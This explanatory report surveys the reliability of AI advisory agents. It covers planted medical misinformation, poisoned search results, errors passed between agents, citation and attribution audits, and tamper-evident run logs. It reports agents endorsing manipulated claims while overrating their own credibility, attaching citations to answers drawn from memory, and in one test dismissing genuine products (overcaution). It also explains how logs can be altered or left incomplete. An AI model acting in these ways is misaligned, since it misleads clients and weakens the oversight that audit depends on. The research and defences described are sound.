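
An agent can also start from a false statement that someone else supplied. Researchers study this by planting a false detail and seeing what the model does with it. For example, they might add a blood test that doesn't exist to a description of a patient. A good answer would question the test rather than interpret the result and perhaps recommend treatment.

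Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested six models in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, and the models repeated or elaborated on the false detail in 50% to 82% of cases. A prompt urging caution reduced the average from 66% to 44%. Newer models have since replaced those in the study, so the figures are better evidence of the mechanism than of current error rates.

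In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which deliberately named something that doesn't exist. Any detailed answer to one of those 45 was therefore unsupported, which made grading easier because the graders didn't have to debate the medicine.

The planted details are artificial, however. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such tests, classes the six-model study among those that do not mimic real use, because it deliberately misrepresents the patient. Real records contain accidental mistakes, which may be less strange than a made-up blood test and so harder to notice.

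A later study by some of the same researchers added one false recommendation to real hospital discharge notes. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a note that told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, which several models accepted as ordinary medical advice. According to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026), the study covered 20 models, and false statements misled them more often in discharge notes than in social media posts. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that larger models tended to do better, with some exceptions.

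The discharge-note result is especially concerning for agents because they often read official records first. Trusting a hospital note more than a social media post is usually sensible, but it makes an error in the note more likely to reach the recommendation, where a doctor may mistake it for the agent's own conclusion.

### False claims on the web

An agent that searches the web can pick up false claims from sources outside the case. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) gives an example from financial regulation, using an invented law and invented websites. The agent was asked for the maximum penalty for using an unlicensed AI agent in a regulated market. Several independent pages gave the correct figure, $2.5 million, and one false page gave $8.7 million. The agent answered incorrectly after seeing the false page.

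Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, measured how often agents recommend a product or service when false material promoting it is placed among real search results. They wrote 44 questions, a quarter on finance and the rest on health, law and consumer technology. None of the false material reached the public web.

Across the four fields, the 13 models endorsed the false claim in 13.4% of cases on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, GPT-5.4-mini did in 0.8% of cases, and Gemini 3 Flash did in 31.4%. The rate depended more on the model than on the field. Investors who use a financial tool often can't tell which model it runs on, and Chen and colleagues worry that cheaper versions may give weaker protection without users being told.

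In about 6% of the cases where the agent did not endorse the product, the false page still moved its answer noticeably towards the false claim. The models also overestimated the credibility of their manipulated answers. On consumer technology questions where the manipulation had succeeded, they rated the credibility of their own answers at 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, while another model, which was not told about the manipulation, rated the same answers at 0.30.

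An instruction to examine sources and cross-check claims helped all three models that received it. The rate fell from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7, but only from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. Agents can also be too cautious. In a small additional test without false material, Claude Sonnet 4.6 dismissed a genuine software product or its add-ons in eight of ten cases.

These rates apply when the false material has reached the search results. They don't measure how often that happens in ordinary use. It may be rare for some questions and common for others.

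They also don't show that agents would do better without the web, since searching can correct errors as well as introduce them. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) looked at which financial advisory firms a model recommends. When the model answered from memory, 39.4% of the firms that the researchers could match to the official US register had disclosed misconduct, compared with 5.1% of all registered firms. Large firms tend to have longer records, but size alone didn't explain the gap. When the model searched the web, the share fell below 5.1%.

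### Errors passed between agents

When several agents share the work, each usually receives a summary of what the others did. If the agent that summarizes a web page leaves out the words "claims against counties are subject to a separate notice rule", the agent that writes the report has no reason to look for them. It would have to reopen the original page to find the omission.

*StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) describes multi-agent systems as highly sensitive to errors in a single step, which can spread from agent to agent and cause a cascade of failures. Xia and colleagues' review of trading systems lists cascades of hallucinations among the field's open problems. In a trading system, one agent might misread an earnings report, a second might forecast the share price from that misreading, and a third might use the forecast to decide how much to buy.

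Liao and colleagues describe another pattern, in which agents repeat the same action without making progress. One agent might keep asking for a court ruling that doesn't exist while another keeps rewording the search. The run can fail this way without any false statement spreading, and pⁿ doesn't describe this case because the error increases the number of steps.

Whole systems can fail often. Liao and colleagues cite earlier work in which HyperAgent, a multi-agent system for software engineering, failed on 74.7% of the tasks in one benchmark. This result is old, comes from another field, and doesn't separate coordination failures from tasks that a single agent would also have failed. Zhou and colleagues, who tested only single agents, note that multi-agent systems may hallucinate less when the agents debate or judge each other.

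### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Repairing a failed run requires finding the error that caused it. Liao and colleagues look for the decisive error, which they define as the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead defines it as the earliest step after which failure was inevitable.

The two definitions can pick out different steps in the same run. In the county hospital example, the plan omitted the word "county", and correcting the plan would probably have saved the run. But the agent could still have followed up the practice guide's mention of the notice rule, so failure became inevitable only when the agent stopped and gave its answer. To prevent a repeat, a developer might need to fix the planning, the note-taking or the rule for when to stop, and a method that returns a single step would point to only one of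 them.

In Liao and colleagues' method, a language model works out which earlier steps each step took information from, then traces the relevant information back from the point where the failure became visible. It marks where an error first appeared, where later steps passed it on and where the agent corrected it. It separately looks for repetitive loops. This produces up to four candidate steps. Without rerunning the agent, the model then judges whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure.

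The researchers tested the new method on 184 failed runs in which experts had marked the decisive step. The multi-agent system was designed by hand in 58 of these runs and assembled by an algorithm in the other 126. The table compares the method with random guessing and with giving a language model the whole log.

| Method | Correct step, hand-designed | Correct step, algorithm-built | Correct agent, hand-designed | Correct agent, algorithm-built |
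|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 4.2% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 29.1% |
| Whole log given to a model | 5.2% | 15.9% | 48.3% | 59.5% |
| Liao and colleagues | 32.8% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 66.7% |

A model that read the whole log was no better than chance at finding the step, although it often named the right agent. The new method did much better but still missed the step in about two-thirds of the hand-designed runs and half of the others. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that naming the agent is easier because one agent may act many times in a run. Naming the agent doesn't help when a single agent did everything, as in the hospital example.

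According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), GPT-4o generated all 184 runs in the test. This is an important weakness because GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer agents may make subtler mistakes that are harder to locate. The tasks were also general ones, not legal, medical or financial. Liao and colleagues also used GPT-4o to locate the mistakes in their main test. A stronger model might do this better, but three newer open-weight models did worse.

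All these methods need a log of what each step received and produced, and they start from a run that someone already knows has failed. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) formally describes a search for the faulty step that returns nothing if the outcome looks normal. The lawyer in the hospital example received a clear answer with two correct citations and would have had no reason to start a search until the county pointed out that the notice was late.

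## What a citation shows about a recommendation

The lawyer in the county hospital example opened both links, saw that the sources supported the agent's sentences, and still missed the deadline for notifying the county. To judge how far to trust a citation, a reader can ask whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, whether it is still valid and authoritative, and whether the model used it. A reader can usually answer the first two questions by opening the link. The third requires some knowledge of the field, and the fourth requires an experiment or a record of the run.

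### Does the source exist?

Models invent web addresses as well as court cases, even when they can search. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested 53,090 links from ten AI systems, including two "deep research" products, which search the web many times and write a long report with citations. When a link didn't open, the researchers looked for the page in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted the link as invented if the archive had no copy.

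Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links did not open, and 3% to 13% were invented by this definition. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research had the highest rate of invented links, 13.3%, compared with 3.5% for OpenAI's product. The archive is incomplete, so some of the pages counted as invented may once have existed. All ten systems date from 2024 or 2025.

A second test included two models from late 2025. On questions about healthcare and medicine, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links and 7.1% of GPT-5.1's did not open. Dead links are fairly easy to fix. When the researchers gave the models a link-checking tool, confirmed dead links fell below 1%, although the tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of links.

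A claim can be true even if its link is bad. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment reports, includes a report that correctly put Synopsys's purchase of Ansys at $35 billion but linked to a page that the archive had no record of.

### Does it support the claim?

Another report in the same test stated that Britain's competition regulator had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024. The link led to the regulator's page on the investigation, which gave the closing date as 3 November. A reader who only glanced at the page would probably have accepted the citation.

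Researchers use two measures for this kind of error. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claim. Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support. Suppose the agent in the hospital example tries again and gives a five-sentence answer:

| Sentence | Sources cited | Citations that support it | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient has two years to file a claim. | Limitation statute, practice guide | 2 of 2 | Yes |
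| The two years start when she discovers the injury. | Two court rulings | 2 of 2 | Yes |
| She must notify the county in writing within one year of the discovery. | Notice statute | 1 of 1 | Yes |
| The notice must go by registered post. | Notice statute | 0 of 1 | No |
| A court can extend the notice deadline for good cause. | None | None | No |

Five of the six citations support their sentences, so precision is 5/6, or 83%. Three of the five sentences have full support, so recall is 3/5, or 60%. If the agent deleted the citation about registered post, precision would rise to 100% and recall would stay at 60%. An agent can therefore achieve high precision by citing very little.

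Low recall doesn't necessarily mean the claims are false. The notice statute may well allow a court to extend the deadline, in which case the last sentence is true and lacks only a citation. Hirsch and colleagues traced 85% of the citation errors in one research system's reports to the agent that assembled those reports. About 31% of that agent's errors were claims that its inputs did not support. The rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving out a source.

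Precision and recall can differ widely. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), an early study with human graders, 89.5% of Bing Chat's citations supported their sentences, but only 58.7% of its sentences were fully supported by their citations.

### SourceCheckup and medical references

SourceCheckup automatically tests whether the sources cited in medical answers support them. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes the first version. The researchers generated questions from Mayo Clinic pages for patients, UpToDate articles for doctors, and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. They split each model's answer into statements, and GPT-4 compared every statement with the sources in the answer. GPT-4 agreed with the consensus of a group of physicians more often than the physicians agreed with one another.

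SourceCheckup counts a statement as supported if any source in the answer supports it, even one cited for a different sentence. Under that rule, the sentence about extending the deadline would count as supported if the notice statute allowed extensions, and support for the hospital answer would be 80% instead of 60%.

In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 800 questions, with about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Between 50% and 90% of answers contained at least one statement that their sources did not fully support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of answers were not fully supported.

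If each statement independently had a 30% chance of being unsupported, only 17% of five-statement answers would have no unsupported statements (0.7⁵). About half of GPT-4o's answers had none, which suggests that unsupported statements cluster in certain answers. The average rate is therefore a poor guide to any one answer.

Some of the errors could affect treatment. One answer in the first version recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the patient in one direction. The source discussed only biphasic defibrillators, which send it in both directions and use less energy. In that version, the sources cited by GPT-4 with web search fully supported only 30% of its answers to the Reddit questions, so the patients least able to check an answer may get the answers with the weakest support. All the models tested are now old.

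### Audits of deep-research reports

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested public search and deep-research products on 303 questions in August 2025. Its "citation accuracy", which is the same as citation precision, was 79% for GPT-5's deep research, 72% for YouChat's, 62% for Copilot's and 58% for Perplexity's. The paper gives Gemini's figure as 50.3% in one place and 40.3% in another. GPT-5 scored only 31% in its ordinary search mode. A language model graded the citations, and its grades correlated only moderately (0.62) with those of human graders.

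Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models as research agents on questions from two existing benchmarks. They checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the specific facts. Again, a language model judged the last two. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Link works | Relevant page | Facts supported |
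|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A user who clicks on a few links will nearly always find a working page on the right subject, but this is a poor indication of whether the page contains the cited facts. However, the standard used for the last column may be too strict. If a citation came at the end of a passage, the researchers applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, some of which it may not have been meant to support. They also marked a claim as failed if the evidence was missing or uncertain, so a failed claim did not necessarily contradict its source.

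When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, although the links still worked. The researchers suggest that the models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources. This matters for advisory agents because they may need dozens of searches to answer a difficult question.

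The two audits used different questions, agents and grading rules, so their results don't show that OpenAI's models got worse between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. Both tested general research, so neither gives a rate for legal, medical or investment advice. In the investment reports in *Deep FinResearch Bench*, 10% to 20% of claims could not be verified from their citations.

### Is the source still valid and authoritative?

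If an agent cited the outdated 2016 ruling in the hospital example to support a three-year period, the citation would pass both previous tests. Similarly, an agent can accurately cite a treatment guideline that a newer one has replaced.

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, treats whether a source is adequate as a separate question from whether it exists and supports the claim. Adequacy depends on the source's date, the type of study, the people it covered and the publisher's authority. For instance, a good trial in adults may be a poor basis for choosing a child's dose.

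Models differ in the kinds of sources they cite. In the tests by Rao and colleagues, 18% of GPT-5.1's links went to Reddit, compared with less than 1% for each of the other two models. A Reddit post can match a claim word for word without being good evidence for it.

Summaries are a less obvious risk. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests agents on questions whose answers they can work out from detailed records, then adds one plausible document that directly states a different answer. The agents did not consistently check the records when such a document was available. An investment agent could similarly take a revenue figure from a news article without opening the company's accounts.

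The audits above largely omit this test. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, found no benchmark that checks the claim, its citation, the cited passage and the reliability of the source together.

### Did the model use the source?

A reader can judge whether a source supports a claim by comparing the two, but the comparison won't show whether the source influenced the model's output. For example, a statute may contain the two-year rule that a model cites it for, but the model may have produced the rule from its training instead of reading it in the statute.

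Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Agent Traces to Trust* that a false item in an agent's memory can also cause an action without providing any support for it. For example, an agent might recommend an investment because of a saved note of a client's mistaken answer about risk.

A reader who only wants to know whether one claim is true can check whether the cited source supports it. For predicting what the agent will do next, it matters more whether the source influenced the answer. If the legislature shortens the two-year period to one year, an agent that reads the statute can update its answer, but one that relies on memory may still answer "two years" and link to the new text.

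In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) use "post-rationalization" to mean that a model reaches an answer first and then finds a source to attach to it. They tested for this in Command R+, a model built for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), by having it answer questions from five retrieved passages. They then copied a few words from an answer into a passage that the model had not cited for those words, and asked the question again. If the model chose its citations by meaning, the copied words should not have changed them.

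When Command R+ repeated the original statement in its answer, it cited the altered passage 57% of the time if that passage was relevant but previously uncited, and 12% of the time if it came from an unrelated document.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with smaller models and added a control to measure how often a model would cite the passage without the copied words. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the episode, even though the article was still available.

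On two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, about one citation in seven moved to the altered passage, and on a third set, about one in eleven did. On questions based on other web pages, the rate was 2.9%. Three search agents trained by rewarding correct answers did no better than the model they started from.

The test shows that matching words can determine which source a model cites, but it doesn't show where the answer came from. The model may have learned Ledger's role from the article and then picked the wrong link. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the altered passage contained the claim's words, so citing it could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages.

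In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested more directly where the answer came from. They changed a fact, such as a year, everywhere it appeared in the retrieved passages and asked the question again. The model had used the passages if it gave the false year, and its memory if it still gave the original year, which no longer appeared in the passages.

Across six small open-weight models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers that could be classified came from the model's memory rather than from the passages it was given. The four models that cited regularly still attached a citation to 89% to 100% of their answers from memory, about the same rate as for answers taken from the passages. A citation therefore did not show that the model had used the source.

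The rate depended on how far the researchers moved the date. For one model, it was 4.6% when they moved the date by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when they moved it by 120 to 200. A model may reject an implausible date but use the same passage when the date is right, so these figures don't directly measure how often models ignore accurate sources. The largest Qwen model sometimes gave the false date but objected that the source seemed wrong, as a good adviser should.

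In a related test of legal reasoning, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026, *Cited but Not Consulted*) gave six models the facts of human rights cases and asked whether a state had violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. Then they asked the same question about Article 3, which prohibits torture. The verdict changed in 31% to 59% of cases, even though the models nearly always named the article they were asked about.

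An unchanged verdict can be correct, since a state may have violated both articles or neither. Rewording the question without changing the article also changed 14% to 23% of the verdicts, so some of the changes seen when the article was changed were probably noise. With only 30 cases per model, the test is weak evidence of how much the models relied on each article, but it gives lawyers a reason not to assume that a verdict depends on the authority cited for it.

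### What correct links leave out

Even if every link passes all four tests, the agent may have left out sources that disagree. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues included 168 questions on debated subjects, often worded to favour one side, such as why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels. Between 55% and 95% of the deep-research answers gave only one side. An investor who asks why a share is cheap could get ten accurate citations to optimistic analysts and none to pessimistic ones.

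*Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) points out that what an agent finds early steers the rest of its search. Its citations can therefore all be accurate even if the evidence it collected is unrepresentative, and this can happen without the agent deliberately excluding anything. To notice the problem, a reader would need to know what else the agent searched for and found.

Comparing several reports can help because an investor could draw different conclusions from two reports even if neither contains a false citation. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two reports on spending by older people in Japan up to 2050. One estimates that total demand could stay stable because each person will spend more. The other focuses on different groups, such as people living alone who need home care and active retirees who travel.

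The most important sentence in a recommendation may also have no source of its own. "Notify the county by 15 January 2027" follows from the notice statute, the date of the scan and the fact that the county runs the hospital, none of which contains the deadline. A strict grader who looked for the date in the statute might mark the sentence as unsupported, although it is correct. To check it, the lawyer has to confirm each premise and the reasoning that connects them.

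When an agent advises a client to hold 60% in stocks, it can cite a source for past returns, but no document states what that particular client should hold. The agent itself infers the allocation from those returns.

### Why links are still useful

A link lets a lawyer who doubts the two-year period open the statute and read the relevant section instead of researching it from scratch. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study in the United States and the Netherlands, doctors described checking an answer's references to judge its quality. One preferred the search tool Perplexity because it showed its sources. Links also help readers catch some errors that would otherwise look like ordinary statements, such as the wrong date for the Amazon investigation.

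A quotation with its exact location saves the reader more time than a link to the whole document. If an agent cites Centene's annual filing, for example, a quotation of the relevant line would show which of the insurer's two revenue figures the agent had used, while a link would not. Some developers already offer such references. Onweller and colleagues note that Anthropic's citation feature can identify the exact characters in a document that a claim relies on.

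Quotations can also improve the report itself. In a research system, Hirsch and colleagues told the agent that assembled the report not to use uncited information and gave it passages copied from the sources instead of another agent's notes. These changes raised recall by about 5 percentage points and precision by 3 to 7 points without making the reports worse.

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that agents should link each important claim to specific evidence and show where sources contradict one another. This would make an agent less likely to omit counterevidence, but only if it had found that evidence in the first place.

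Quotations can still mislead when taken out of context. In two of the systems that Hirsch and colleagues tested, this happened to 4% and 6% of the copied passages. A sentence from a court opinion, for instance, may only summarise the losing side's argument, so a lawyer should also read the surrounding text.

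## Logs of an agent's run: what they record and what they can prove

Suppose the lawyer in the county hospital example files the claim in October 2027, and in mid-December the county replies that nobody notified it in time. The lawyer wants to know how the agent missed the notice rule. The agent's answer doesn't help, because both of its citations are correct, but a log of the run might.

### What a useful log holds

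An agent depends on many parts that change separately. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, a system for recording agent runs, points out that the model, its instructions, its tools and the documents it finds can each cause a wrong answer, so a record of only one of them can't rule out the others. A useful log therefore includes:

- the exact version of the model and its settings;
- the instructions it received from the developer and the user;
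- every search query, including filters such as the jurisdiction;
- the text that each search returned, as it stood at the time, because a link may later lead to a different version;
- every tool call, with its inputs and its result;
- whatever the agent read from memory or saved to it;
- human approvals, with the name of the person and any changes they made;
- a link from each claim in the recommendation to the passage or result behind it.

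The last item makes it a source-linked log. For the hospital run, a shortened and invented version might look like this:

| Record | Time | Event | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:11 | Start | Model version 4.2; instructions version 12; the lawyer's question in full |
| 2 | 10:02:19 | Plan | Find the limitation period, find when it starts, work out the date |
| 3 | 10:02:24 | Search | "medical negligence limitation period", this state only |
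| 4 | 10:02:26 | Results | Full text of 30 documents, including the limitation statute and a practice guide |
| 5 | 10:03:40 | Note | Summary of the practice guide, made from record 4 |
| 6 | 10:04:02 | Calculation | 15 January 2026 + 2 years = 15 January 2028 |
| 7 | 10:04:15 | Answer | "File by 15 January 2028", with links to the statute and a ruling in record 4 |
| 8 | 10:31:50 | Approval | The lawyer accepts the answer without changes |

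Record 4 shows that the search returned the notice rule, on page 19 of the practice guide, and record 5 shows that the agent left it out of its note.

*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), a study of financial agents, describes an agent that handled the same faulty data record three times. Each time, it called the same four tools in the same order and passed the problem to a person. In one run, it searched for similar past cases with a phrase that matched nothing, while in the other two it used a different phrase and found an entry summarising 50 such cases. A log that listed only the tool names would have been much less useful, because the three runs would have looked identical.

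The way a log is organised also affects how much evidence an auditor can find in it. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested this by having a language model look for particular pieces of evidence in 44 records of agents developing trading strategies. The model found all of the evidence when the files were arranged by stage of work and linked to one another, but only 43% when the same files were not organised this way, and 28% when it had only the final files. The researchers could reconstruct all 44 decisions from the organised records and none from the others.

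### The provenance graph

A log lists events in order, but the order doesn't show how they are connected. The agent may have written its answer after reading the practice guide without using the guide at all. Wang and colleagues therefore represent a run as a provenance graph. Its points are pieces of content, such as documents, notes and claims, and events, such as searches and tool calls. Nine types of link connect them, in four families:

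| Family | Links | Example from the hospital run | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | use, generate, update | The summarising step used the guide and generated the note | Usually read it from the log |
| Content | derive | The note is a condensed version of the guide | Check whether one text was made from the other |
| Cause | trigger, depend on | The answer depended on the note | Usually change the note and run the later steps again |
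| Meaning | support, contradict, invalidate | The statute supports "two years" | Read and compare the texts |

The families separate support from influence. The last column also matters to a company that wants better accountability. Even a perfectly detailed log doesn't contain the "depend on" and "support" links, because someone has to work them out by experiment or by judgement. Wang and colleagues recommend recording each step, then spending the rest of the budget on the ability to rerun parts of a run and on a consistent procedure for judging support.

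They also recommend labelling each link with its origin. The software around the model can record that a search took place. A person or another model can infer afterwards that a passage supports a claim. The agent can also declare a link, as it does whenever it writes a citation, but this is the weakest kind of evidence. Without labels, a reader of the graph can't tell which links were recorded and which are guesses.

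Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and found that few systems keep detailed records that serve several purposes, such as checking claims, locating faults and supporting audits. None of the 25 entries in their benchmark catalogue tests the whole chain, from evidence and tool results through memory to the final answer and the repair of errors. One obstacle is that measuring a log's completeness requires knowing about events the log missed. The descriptions of the reviewed systems also don't show that anyone could detect later changes to the records.

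Their review started from 15 chosen works and followed citations, so it may have missed some systems. But Seyedkazemi Ardebili read the documentation of eleven widely used tools for tracing agents in June 2026 and found that none offered cryptographic protection against undetected changes. (NovaFabric is meant to fill that gap, so its developer has an interest in the result.)

### How a hash chain reveals a change

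The company that runs the agent usually also keeps the log, and it may have a reason to alter the log after a serious mistake. A tamper-evident log lets other people detect alterations but doesn't prevent them.

The usual method relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing one comma gives a completely different one. The function is designed to make it impractical to find a second text with the same hash.

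A hash chain applies this to a series of records r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on. Each record gets a chain value:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ∥ rᵢ)

H is the hash function, and ∥ means joining two texts end to end. For the first record, the software joins a fixed starting value h₀ to r₁ and hashes the result to get h₁. For the second, it joins h₁ to r₂ and hashes that to get h₂. Each hash therefore depends on its own record and on every record before it.

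Suppose an employee of the agent's developer deletes page 19 of the practice guide from record 4, so that the agent appears never to have received the notice rule. An auditor checks the log by recalculating every chain value from the beginning. (The values here are invented and shortened to four characters.)

| Record | Value stored during the run | Value recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|
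| 3 | d42b | d42b |
| 4 | 7f36 | 0b8d |
| 5 | a81e | c359 |
| 6 | 2cd4 | 66f1 |
| 7 | e905 | 18ba |
| 8 | 3b70 | f2c6 |

The values match for records 1 to 3 but not for record 4 or any later record, so the auditor knows that someone changed record 4. The later records are intact, but their values differ because each value depends on the one before it.

However, the employee could also replace the stored values with the recalculated ones, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. Every check would then succeed. A hash chain that only the developer holds is therefore weak evidence in a dispute with the developer.

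Storing a chain value outside the developer's control makes later changes to the log detectable. If the software had sent the final value, 3b70, to the law firm when the run ended, the firm would notice that the altered log ended in f2c6 instead. An independent timestamping service can serve the same purpose. The outside copy would not reveal any edits the employee made before the value was sent.

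A digital signature can also protect a log. Only the holder of a secret key can produce one, but anyone can check it, so an employee who can edit the log but can't use the key can't sign the altered version. The key holder can still sign a false record, and Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that no later check in NovaFabric would detect this. NovaFabric did detect all three kinds of tampering in its own tests.

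### Events that nobody recorded

A hash chain protects only the records that were logged. If the agent ran two searches and the software logged one, the chain will still be valid even though the log is incomplete. Cutting records off the end also leaves a valid chain, so the loss will go undetected unless someone else has the final hash value or knows how many records there should be.

Khatchadourian tested how easily such omissions escape notice. In September 2026, two small models each worked through eight simple accounting cases three times, for a total of 48 runs. Each model's three runs of a case matched perfectly. After Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call from every record, the runs still matched perfectly, because the same call was missing from all of them. They also matched after every tool call was deleted, and a check of the file format accepted all the damaged records.

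Checking the log for calls to tools that the task required found the deletions in only half of the runs, because the tools were optional in the rest. Comparing the log with a second record, made by the software that carries out the tool calls, found the deletions in all 48 runs and raised no false alarms. But both records came from the same program, so the comparison would miss any event that neither captured.

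In tests on ten scenarios, NovaFabric, software built to record agents' runs, captured every expected call to a model and every expected call through a common tool protocol. But its records were only about 65% complete across all the types of evidence that each scenario should have produced.

### Recording decisions made by people

A log of one run doesn't show who decided to deploy the agent. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose a record that covers a system's whole history. In their hypothetical example, a customer follows a bank chatbot's guidance on mortgages, then learns that the recommended mortgage doesn't suit their income. Months later, the bank has to establish which version of the chatbot the customer used, what instructions it had and who approved its release. In many organisations, these facts are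 scattered across emails, configuration files and several software tools.

In the proposed design, small add-ons to the bank's existing software report each event, such as a new round of training, a release or a change of instructions. In the same record, people can approve a release, allow a temporary exception to a rule, or attest to a fact such as the right to use certain data. Each of these decisions includes a name, a reason and the versions it applies to. A hash chain links all the events. An auditor can check the chain, filter the events for one chatbot and compare two versions.

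Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source version to show that this takes few changes to existing software. To protect privacy, the record can hold hashes and shortened summaries of conversations instead of the full text. It would then show which version of the chatbot advised the customer but not what the chatbot told them, unless the bank kept the conversation elsewhere. The researchers expect the bank would still have to study its detailed logs and interview staff to find out why the advice was unsuitable.

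### A draft standard

If every developer invents its own log format, an auditor has to learn a new one for each agent. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The proposal has no official standing yet. The IETF's page for the first version, from March 2026, lists it as an individual's draft that none of its publication streams has adopted. The second version, from August 2026, expires on 19 February 2027 unless a new one replaces it. The IETF asks people to cite such drafts only as "work in progress".

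The format has twelve mandatory fields, including the time, the agent's identity and version, the type of action, its outcome and the hash of the previous record. The August version adds a field that shows whether the software wrote the record before or after the action. If a firm's rules require a lawyer to approve advice before a client receives it, a record written afterwards doesn't prove that anyone waited for the approval.

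Sharif also distinguishes agents that write their own logs from those logged by a separate program that monitors their traffic. An agent that logs itself could omit actions or alter the record of them, so the draft recommends separate logging at its higher levels of trust.

Used alone, the format has a serious weakness for advisory agents. Recording which language model the agent used is optional, although the model is the part most likely to have caused a strange answer. The draft also bars raw inputs and outputs from the log and requires hashes of search terms and results instead. In the hospital example, such a log would show that the agent ran a search and received something, but nobody could find page 19 in it. The developer would have to keep the full text in a separate system, as the draft allows. Comparing hashes could then show whether the stored text was the original.

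### Running the agent again

A lawyer who doubts the log might want to replay the run, that is, run the agent again from the recorded inputs to see whether it gives the same recommendation. Replay often fails, even with a complete log.

A model's output can vary because most systems choose each word partly at random. Setting the "temperature", which controls this randomness, to zero makes the model always choose the most likely word, but its output can still vary. Providers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can slightly change the numbers the model calculates. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses, and everything after it may change too. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which a large model at temperature zero gave 80 different answers to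 1,000 identical requests.

The provider may also have retired or updated the model by the time of the dispute. Web pages and databases change too. If the legal database added a cross-reference from the limitation statute to the notice statute in 2027, an agent that repeated the search could easily find the notice rule. Someone might then wrongly conclude that the original agent had seen the cross-reference and ignored it.

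Khatchadourian and Franco measured how much models' output varies in financial work. They gave five models three tasks: answering questions about banks' annual filings, summarising information for clients, and writing database queries. Each model did each task 16 times at each of two temperatures, for a total of 480 runs. At temperature zero, two small models gave identical output every time. On the questions about filings, the rate of identical output was 75% for Llama-3.3-70B, 56% for a Mistral model, and 12.5% for GPT-OSS-120B, the largest model.

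They conclude that small models suit regulated work better. But five models are too few to show that size is the cause, and with only 16 runs, the true figure for GPT-OSS-120B could plausibly be from 3.5% to 36%. The test also required identical wording, so it counted the same facts in a different order as a change. A small model can also give the same wrong answer every time.

Newer agents tend to repeat their decisions but not the work behind them. In July 2026, Khatchadourian had GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 handle 100 invented cases three times each. Half were alerts about suspicious transactions and half were errors in financial data. For each case, the score is the share of the three runs that match the most common result:

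| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| The tools and their order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
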